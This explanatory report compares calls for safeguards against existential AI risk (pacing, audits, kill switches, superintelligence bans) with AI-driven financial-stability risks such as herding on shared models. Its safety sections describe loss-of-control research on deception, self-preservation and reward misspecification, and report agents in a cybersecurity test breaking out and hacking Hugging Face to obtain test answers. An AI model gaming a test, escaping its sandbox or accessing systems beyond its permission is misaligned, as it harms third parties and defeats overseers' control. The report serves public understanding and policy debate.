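# Calls for safeguards against existential threats from AI, and how they relate to near-term financial and economic risks

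## What are the two kinds of worry about AI?

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) fall into two broad groups. Some concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Others concern near-term risk, which covers harm that AI already causes or that people expect within a few years, such as a market crash, job losses or biased lending. A prominent warning of each kind appeared in 2023.

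On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that reducing the chance of AI wiping out humanity "should be a global priority", and they put the danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the organisers' explanation, in a preamble, that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. The statement was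 general enough for many people to sign, but it gave no mechanism, date or probability.

The other warning came in August, when Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the *New York Times* that AI "will be the center of future crises, future financial crises". *SEC Chair Gary Gensler predicts A.I. 'will be the center of future crises'* (Morris and Daniel, 2023) reports that he expected the United States to have two or three dominant AI models. Many firms would then rely on the same information and act alike at the same time, which economists call herding.

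Each side knew about the other's concern. In his speech that July, *“Isaac Newton to AI” Remarks before the National Press Club*, Gensler (2023) said that some leading technologists were "quite serious and fearful of AI becoming our 'overlords'". He called this one of several important policy debates, then turned to market dominance and financial stability. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its press release that people must address the harms AI was already causing, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, asked governments to also confront the threat to human existence.

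### What the main terms mean

Much of the argument about existential risk from AI concerns loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is doing things they do not want. People worry mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three conditions for a severe loss of control over an AI system. The report reviews the science, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. First, the system would have to be able to undermine human control, for instance by hiding its actions from monitors and carrying out long plans. Second, it would have to tend to use that ability against people's intentions. Third, people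 would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity to do so.

The propensity is the least intuitive of these, since nobody sets out to build a disobedient machine. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Training had produced a goal that looked right until conditions changed. According to a further argument, known as instrumental convergence, a sufficiently goal-directed system would tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because those things help with almost any goal. Some experts consider extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

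Financial authorities use different terms. They aim for financial stability, the ability of banks, markets and payment systems to keep working through shocks. The main threat to it is systemic risk, a term the two fields use with different meanings.

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one firm or in one market disrupts the whole system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), which created a board to watch for such risks, adds that the disruption must have the potential to do serious damage to the real economy. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, separately defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models'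 reach or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The two definitions overlap only partly. A frontier model that escaped its developer's control could pose a systemic risk under the AI Act without affecting any bank. A crash that began with simple trading software would be systemic in the financial sense but fall outside the Act's definition. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" in a third sense, for the effects of widespread AI use on society and the economy, such as changes in the labour market.

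Five authorities come up repeatedly on the financial side:

- The Federal Reserve is the central bank of the United States. It sets interest rates and supervises large banks.
- The SEC oversees US securities markets, including stock exchanges, brokers and investment advisers.
- The Bank of England is the United Kingdom's central bank and supervises its banks and insurers.
- The European Central Bank sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro and directly supervises their largest banks.
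- The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies. It monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations, which its members have no legal duty to adopt.

The SEC is a typical sectoral regulator, an authority whose powers cover one industry. This partly explains Gensler's emphasis. He described the agency as "technology neutral", meaning that it polices outcomes in securities markets regardless of the tools that produced them. Its statutory duties do not include protecting humanity from existential threats.

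### How the worries differ

The most obvious difference is the size of the harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) arranges AI risks on a scale from local to catastrophic to existential. It places the catastrophic level at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, with eventual recovery still possible. One of its historical examples is the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity could never recover, so nobody could learn from the mistake. A financial crisis of the sort Gensler had in mind would normally fall well below both levels. But the paper places some economic events in the middle of the scale, including mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies and AI-written malware that cripples a country's financial system.

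In the AI Act, "risk" means the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. By that definition, someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still rank it above a probable market crash, because extinction would be far more severe. Others may refuse to compare the two because they doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of extinction.

The time horizons of the two worries are closer than the labels "near-term" and "existential" suggest. Vereckey's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance* quotes Gensler describing an AI-driven crisis as "the crisis of 2032 or 2028". In October 2023 he again pointed to the late 2020s or early 2030s and called a crisis "nearly unavoidable" if rules came too late, according to SiliconANGLE's *SEC chair Gary Gensler warns unregulated AI could lead to financial crisis* (2023). Some forecasts place existential danger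 at least as early. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes one, *AI 2027*, in which AI agents become very good at AI research, improve their successors at an increasing pace and soon far surpass human ability.

The two kinds of worry differ more clearly in their evidence, although less cleanly than critics of existential risk sometimes suppose. Bengio and colleagues note that some AI risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical support, while the case for risks from future capabilities depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) tried to grade that case by examining 19 empirical studies for evidence of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic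 deception, self-preservation and self-replication. For each study, three of the team independently judged whether the test measured the intended property, whether it covered the property's full range, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

The overall verdict was "weakly plausible", a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Six of the eight properties received that grade. The evidence on self-copying was mixed, and the evidence on situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned slightly against. No study scored highly on whether its findings would apply to real use.

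Uuk and Koivula work at the Future of Life Institute, the group behind a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, so their modest grade does not come from hostility to the worry. They also concede that their sample probably favours striking positive results. On the other hand, the studies cover models only up to mid-2025, which later systems have overtaken. The evidence is also weak partly because a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour may be one that no responsible researcher would run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes the evidence researchers have about component abilities from evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control, but says early signs make highly autonomous, goal-directed systems "an imminent concern".

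Gensler's warning was also a forecast. In 2023 he could not point to a financial crisis centred on AI, but he did have a precedent. Vereckey's summary of the 2020 paper Gensler wrote with Lily Bailey, then his research assistant, mentions the financial sector's overreliance on three credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Regulators have seen many firms rely on the same flawed judgement and fail together. Nobody has seen a civilisation lose control of its machines, and one that did so completely might not recover.

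The last difference between the two worries is responsibility. A financial adviser who uses AI still owes clients a duty of care, as Gensler insisted, and the SEC can enforce it. The Hill's *SEC chairman warns of risk to financial systems from AI* (2023) also describes a rule the agency proposed in July 2023 on conflicts of interest in advisers' technology. But Gensler acknowledged that the usual tools for managing models deal mainly with risks at individual firms, and that dangers to the whole system would need new thinking.

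No comparable body was responsible for existential risk in 2023. The Center for AI Safety called for "global action" on the scale of past cooperation over nuclear war, but didn't name a body to lead it. The gap has since narrowed somewhat in Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes developers assess four risks in every case: loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The duty to assess these risks therefore falls first on the companies that build the models, whereas financial rules mostly bind the companies that use them.

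### Why "near-term" and "existential" are not opposites

"Near-term" describes when a harm arrives and "existential" describes how bad it is, so a danger can be both. The habit of treating them as rival categories grew out of an older division in AI ethics between "near-term" and "long-term" research. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) criticizes that division.

Prunkl and Whittlestone found that writers used the two labels to mix four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree. The labels seem natural because the answers often go together, but this isn't always so. For example, Prunkl and Whittlestone say that the injustice current algorithms perpetuate might leave lasting and irreversible inequality, even though the technology is ordinary.

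Confusion about the labels has also led people to argue against claims their opponents had not made. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for existential risk with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. The researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem now.

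Gensler's warning also doesn't fit well into the old division. It concerned technology that already existed or was close to existing, and an event perhaps five or ten years away. The warning involved considerable uncertainty, and the damage it described would be severe but recoverable.

### How the worries might be related

The two worries may compete, because governments may not have enough time, staff, money and legislative effort for both. In TechTarget's *A look at 'risk of extinction from AI' statement*, Chirag Shah of the University of Washington compared too much concern with extinction to building fallout shelters while people go hungry. Brookings also argued from limited resources in July 2025, urging policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks. That article also relied on a belief that AI progress had slowed, which is now out of date, but resources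 would be scarce at any speed of progress. The worries could also compete if a safeguard against one danger made the other worse, for example if slowing AI development hurt an economy that depended on investment in it.

The worries might instead be largely independent. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, asked "Why not both?" in the same TechTarget article. His question is more persuasive if different people do the work under different laws. An SEC lawyer who drafts rules on advisers' conflicts of interest probably wouldn't otherwise be testing frontier models for deception, nor would a laboratory researcher be inspecting brokers. This view depends on whether the two efforts draw on the same budgets, experts and legislative time.

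The two kinds of worry could also reinforce each other, because either the dangers or the remedies are connected. Bengio and colleagues list financial systems among the critical settings where a loss of control would do more damage, and permission to initiate financial transactions among the powers that increase the potential harm. Grey and Segerie argue more broadly that present trends could escalate into catastrophe. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with limited resources not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to divert staff and money from risks with stronger evidence. They add that persuasion and self-copying matter for deliberate misuse as well as loss of control, so regulators can learn something about both from one set of tests.

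## What safeguards do people who fear an AI catastrophe ask for?

People who fear an AI catastrophe ask for safeguards that range from more disclosure by companies to a permanent ban on the most powerful systems. Most of them accept some version of the argument that capable AI agents may gain from acquiring power whatever their goals are, that training may not give them the goals people want, and that AI that helps build its successors may advance faster than people can oversee it.

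### The argument and its critics

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a much-discussed version of the argument in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out as six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI agents with enough power and independence to matter.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
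3. It will be much harder to build agents with the right goals than agents with the wrong goals that still look worth deploying.
4. Some of the agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost its power completely.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. In 2021 he assigned them 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which gives about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. These are one philosopher's judgements. A critic who assigns a much lower probability to just one claim can reach a much lower overall risk.

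Wrong goals could arise because developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want. Thorstad describes researchers who wanted a system to stack a red toy brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top. The system turned the red brick on its end and let go. A system's goal can also differ from the intended one in new conditions, as with the agent that ignored the moved coin. Developers might not notice, because large models are hard to interpret and a system with unwanted goals could have reason to hide them.

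The claim about power-seeking rests on instrumental convergence. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that agents would therefore pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, as the argument requires. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

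Some researchers have tried to prove the point mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues defined power as an agent's ability to reach valuable states, and aimed to show that under most reward functions an agent does better by keeping its options open. Thorstad concludes that such theorems also fail to show that agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. He adds that language models understand human values far better than the simple game-playing agents in many of the standard examples. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

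An AI that knows what people want may still not act on it, though. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Models that capable could almost certainly have explained why this was wrong. However, OpenAI had reduced one model's tendency to refuse, and the agents were seeking test answers rather than control of humanity.

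Carlsmith's argument also needs only some agents to seek power, whereas Thorstad asks its defenders to show that a wide range would. With many developers and many copies of each model, a rare failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad's criticism still weakens the idea that nearly any sufficiently capable agent would try to take over. The remaining question is which goals particular training methods produce, and researchers can only answer it by examining real systems.

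Carlsmith's timetable allowed for decades, but the matter became more urgent in 2026 because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of building better AI systems. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, report in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026) that AI writes most new code at several leading companies. No disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. It is unclear how much the automation speeds up progress, and the companies publish no systematic figures that would settle the question. Sarma and colleagues also warn that, even without runaway improvement, anyone who compromised an AI research agent could subtly influence later systems, because these agents have insider access to a company's code, data and models.

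### Disclosure and outside evaluators

The mildest proposals would let outsiders see more of what happens inside AI companies. In August 2026 Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, to track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that federal evaluators could ask companies for internal figures, including estimates of the work AI completes without human review, and would have to test this research ability directly before a model's release. The bill would help fill the reporting gap that RAND identified, but participation would remain voluntary, so a company with worrying figures could decline to share them.

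Two other bills from July, described in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), would go further. Senator Mark Warner's bill proposes a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more intrusive form of inspection. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a three-step plan that begins by giving outside specialists, called embedded evaluators, permanent, employee-like access to each frontier AI company. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes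 work alongside a bank's own staff. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

The US government then endorsed a looser version. On 29 September President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company promises technical controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so the audits may be hard to compare.

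In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi finds that even companies that have let evaluators in haven't given them everything an employee would see, partly because they want to protect intellectual property. He also doubts that audits will have much effect unless a bad result has consequences.

### Limits on the pace of progress

Some people who fear a catastrophe also want a way to slow AI development, which inspection alone would not do. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safeguards can keep up. The signatories warned that capabilities might soon accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.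 They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development but did not demand that it be slowed yet. The Decoder found considerable disagreement among them. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. OpenAI as a company said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

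By September Amodei thought that point had come, because of AI's growing ability to build its successors and the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The remaining two steps of his plan address the pace of AI development. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult. Democratic governments would then seek verifiable agreements with authoritarian ones. He believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

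Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support for the proposal. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Without the US and Chinese governments, there is nobody to carry out the plan's international step.

In a more detailed second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. The speed limit is the most specific new idea. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study each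 model before it influenced its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compared the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety work. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and competitors are still releasing new models. A six-week delay at one company won't slow the field much if the others carry on, so Amodei's case depends on getting them to slow down too.

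The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, takes a different approach. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose defining thresholds at which automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would offer it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing AI. Little would be lost if the danger never materialised, but somebody would have to choose the thresholds in advance. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing AI research outweigh the disadvantages, and for now they recommend preparation.

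### Pauses

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, is the best-known demand for a pause. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The laboratories did not pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium.

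Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too primitive to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but the letter also asked for shared safety protocols and outside audits, which people could have started on with any model. Three years later, staff complained in their petition that the tools to govern the pace of AI still didn't exist.

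Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, raised the idea of a pause again in September 2026. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *'A gamble with our lives'* (Hajdari, 2026) reports his suggestion that avoiding a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

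The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a possible international pause in *AI 2040: Plan A*. The United States and China would jointly stop frontier AI research for a couple of years while they built safeguards and checked each other's compliance. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale because it relies on leaders setting aside politics and self-interest, but adds that existing AI could drive years of economic growth even if frontier development stopped.

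Amodei opposes a pause even now because he considers it infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, doesn't want to delay AI's benefits, and believes that companies can build AI safely. The fear of losing to China doesn't apply to a pause that China joins and that others can verify. thezvi therefore asks Amodei whether he would accept a pause that included every relevant party. thezvi also finds no explanation in the essay for Amodei's confidence that companies can build AI safely.

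### Bans

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for doing so and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The statement set no end date for the prohibition and did not specify who would enforce it.

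Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Hajdari says they unveiled it on 3 September 2026, but a press release that day from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it "forthcoming legislation". They presented the bill itself on 23 September, still without a number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

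The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before public release. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The United States would also have to seek international agreements on a ban, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

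What the bill would ban depends largely on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's initial summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which arguably includes existing models. The later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill also prohibits certain "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people, which many current models probably have.

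ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, objected that a US ban would deprive Americans of benefits and give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risk. This argument is strongest against the domestic pause, which would bind only American companies until other countries agreed to something similar.

When the bill appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks narrower measures have a better chance, such as whistleblower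 protection, compulsory incident reporting and kill switches.

### How dangerous are current models?

Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he thinks dismissing it would be a mistake, because a more capable group of agents that was similarly misaligned could have done catastrophic damage. Similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

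The warnings from company staff also concern the next few years more than the present. Axios stresses that nobody is calling AI an imminent high-level threat, and admits that outsiders can't validate such vague warnings. This evidence does little to support claims that current models are about to cause a catastrophe. It better supports pacing, because a safety margin that comes from limited capability will shrink as models improve.

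### Do the companies have other motives?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem more powerful and to win rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Axios reports both accusations against Anthropic and OpenAI, and each needs a separate answer.

The timing gives some support to the charge of hype. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had already submitted a draft share prospectus when Amodei published his first essay. Its shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the second essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, adds that nobody outside the company can verify the original date of the postponed training run. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, listing it among the risks to the business.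 As the post concedes, a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, so some delay probably occurred.

Other evidence doesn't fit the hype theory well. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed. Hubinger said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one, which makes it look less competent. Coxon made his accusations as he left. Hinton, Sanders and many others who voice the same fear don't run AI companies. Marketing doesn't convincingly explain all of this, though none of it shows that the fear is correct.

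The worry about shutting out rivals is harder to dismiss. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei's plan would let the leading companies write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker. A waiting period imposed on every frontier developer could keep the current leaders ahead, and newcomers might struggle more to afford audits. But Amodei also wants federal law to let states pass stricter rules and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, which is usually the opposite of what a company mainly interested in protecting itself would want.

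Some critics accept that Anthropic's fears are sincere but object to its conduct. thezvi argues that the company is racing to superintelligence to set an example on safety, and that this draws its rivals into the race. According to Hajdari, Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but feel trapped, because they believe less careful developers would take their place if they slowed down.

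In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models whenever it could no longer follow its own safety procedures, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A letter from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes the 2023 promise alongside similar ones that Meta and OpenAI made in 2025. Because Anthropic could withdraw its promise without anyone's permission, outsiders have good reason to want rules they can enforce, even if they believe the company is sincere.

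## How could AI cause a financial crisis?

AI could help cause a financial crisis even if humans kept full control of it. Banks, investors and their customers might each adopt it for sensible reasons yet together make the financial system more fragile.

A loss at one firm becomes a crisis when it spreads. The Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (2025), in *A Policymaker's View Of Financial Stability*, traces how this happened in 2008. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers defaulted, a money market fund could no longer pay investors the dollar per share they expected. Investors rushed to withdraw from such funds, which then bought less of the short-term debt that financed many car loans. Car sales plummeted, and unemployment in Michigan, where Cook was teaching, passed 14% in 2009. Anyone who predicts an AI-driven crisis has to describe a similar chain of events, from a trigger to losses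 across the economy.

Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey looked for such chains in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), written before Gensler became chair of the SEC. They argued that wide adoption of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, could make financial firms more alike and more interconnected, and open gaps in regulation. Vereckey lists their five pathways: shared data, model design, inadequate regulation, coordination between algorithms, and customer-facing software such as advice chatbots.

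Later work has concentrated on four mechanisms: herding, the failure of a common supplier, trading programs that learn to collude, and AI agents that move bank deposits. *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), a speech that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave in Milan on 16 November, giving his own views, covers all of these except supplier failure. These four mechanisms come from how people use AI within finance, but a crisis could also start with an AI-enabled cyberattack or with losses on the debt that funds the AI boom.

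### Herding on shared models and data

Gensler and Bailey expected models built on the same datasets to produce "highly correlated predictions", as Vereckey quotes them. They also saw other reasons why models might be similar. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) cites their point that few people can build these models, and that they tend to have similar backgrounds and training. Regulation could also make models more alike. And if many customers took investment advice from similar chatbots, they might all buy or sell the same kind of asset.

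Barr described a modern version, in which traders use a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports his concern that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could then disrupt markets broadly. If the models all recommend selling, prices fall. Funds that bought assets with borrowed money may then have to sell to repay their lenders, pushing prices down further. TNOnline's *Barr alerta para riscos à estabilidade financeira* reports his warning that heavy borrowing by hedge funds could produce such cascading sales.

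Sharing a model matters even if the model is as good as any other. Suppose ten lenders each have a 5% chance of misjudging a shock, such as by underestimating how many borrowers will default if house prices fall. The average number of lenders that get it wrong is 0.5 whether or not they share a model, but the chance that many get it wrong together is far higher if they do.

| Arrangement | Expected errors | At least one lender errs | Five or more err | All ten err |
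|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 0.5 | 40% | 0.006% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Two independent models, each used by five lenders | 0.5 | 9.75% | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| One shared model | 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The chance that five or more lenders err in the same year is about 6 in 100,000 if their models are independent, but 5 in 100, nearly 800 times as high, if they all use the same model. Years with any errors are less frequent with a shared model, so the system would usually look safer until a bad year came. A supervisor who inspected one lender at a time would find the same 5% risk at each, whether or not they shared a model.

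Better models only partly solve the problem. If the shared model were five times as accurate, the chance of a joint error would be 1 in 100, still more than 150 times the chance with independent models. Adding a second supplier makes all ten lenders much less likely to fail together but nearly doubles the chance that at least five fail. Real lenders fall somewhere between the shared and independent cases, because even separately built models learn from the same economic history.

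Markets can price assets well even when individual traders are naive, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this may fail when trading agents run the same underlying model and so make the same mistakes. The economist Jon Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that public authorities may rely on the same few frontier models as private firms. A supervisor that uses the same model as a firm could miss the firm's errors.

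People have herded without AI. Gensler's examples, in Regulatory Compliance Watch's *‘Deep learning’ foreshadows risks, says Gensler*, were subprime mortgages before 2008, certain shares in the dot-com bubble and the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Older trading software has also led to herding, as in the "quant quake" of August 2007, when funds that used similar statistical methods suffered heavy losses at the same time.

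There is less evidence of herding by newer AI. The Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026) reports a small case that Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, described at a Federal Reserve conference in May. On prediction markets, people can bet on whether a politician will say a particular word at a press conference. They bet too much on familiar words, so anyone who always bet "no" made money. About two hours after the *Wall Street Journal* described this strategy, many AI-written trading programs began to copy it. They crowded into the same trade very quickly, but the market was tiny, and the main effect was presumably to remove a pricing error.

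Kedrosky also simulated a market with AI traders that observed everything that happened, including the results of each other's actions, and adapted almost immediately. Once they made up about 6% of the market, or even less, trading became synchronised and the market went through a series of crises. He called this work purely experimental, and the result depends on the traders having those abilities. Barr said that, as far as he knew, firms were not yet using generative AI for large-scale autonomous trading. The evidence for market-wide herding by modern AI therefore comes from simulation, although herding has been observed among people and simpler programs.

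### Failure of a common supplier

Herding can happen while every system is working normally. Another danger is third-party concentration, in which many firms depend on a few outside suppliers. One supplier's breakdown can then interrupt all of its customers at once.

Suppose several large banks use one company's model to screen payments for fraud and to help manage their trading. An outage, a faulty update or a cyberattack disables it. The banks must either let payments through unchecked or delay them. Their traders, unsure how much risk they are carrying, quote worse prices or stop trading. Companies waiting for payments then run short of cash, even if they never used the model. If the banks all turn to the same backup supplier, it may not have enough capacity.

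Economies of scale encourage this dependence. Powerful models need scarce computing capacity, skilled staff and data, so a large supplier can spread its costs over many customers while a new one struggles to enter the market. Leonardo Gambacorta, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, links the concentrated AI supply chain both to dependence on third parties and to more uniform behaviour. Misjudgements shared because of that uniformity can go unnoticed for years, unlike a supplier's outage, which is obvious within minutes.

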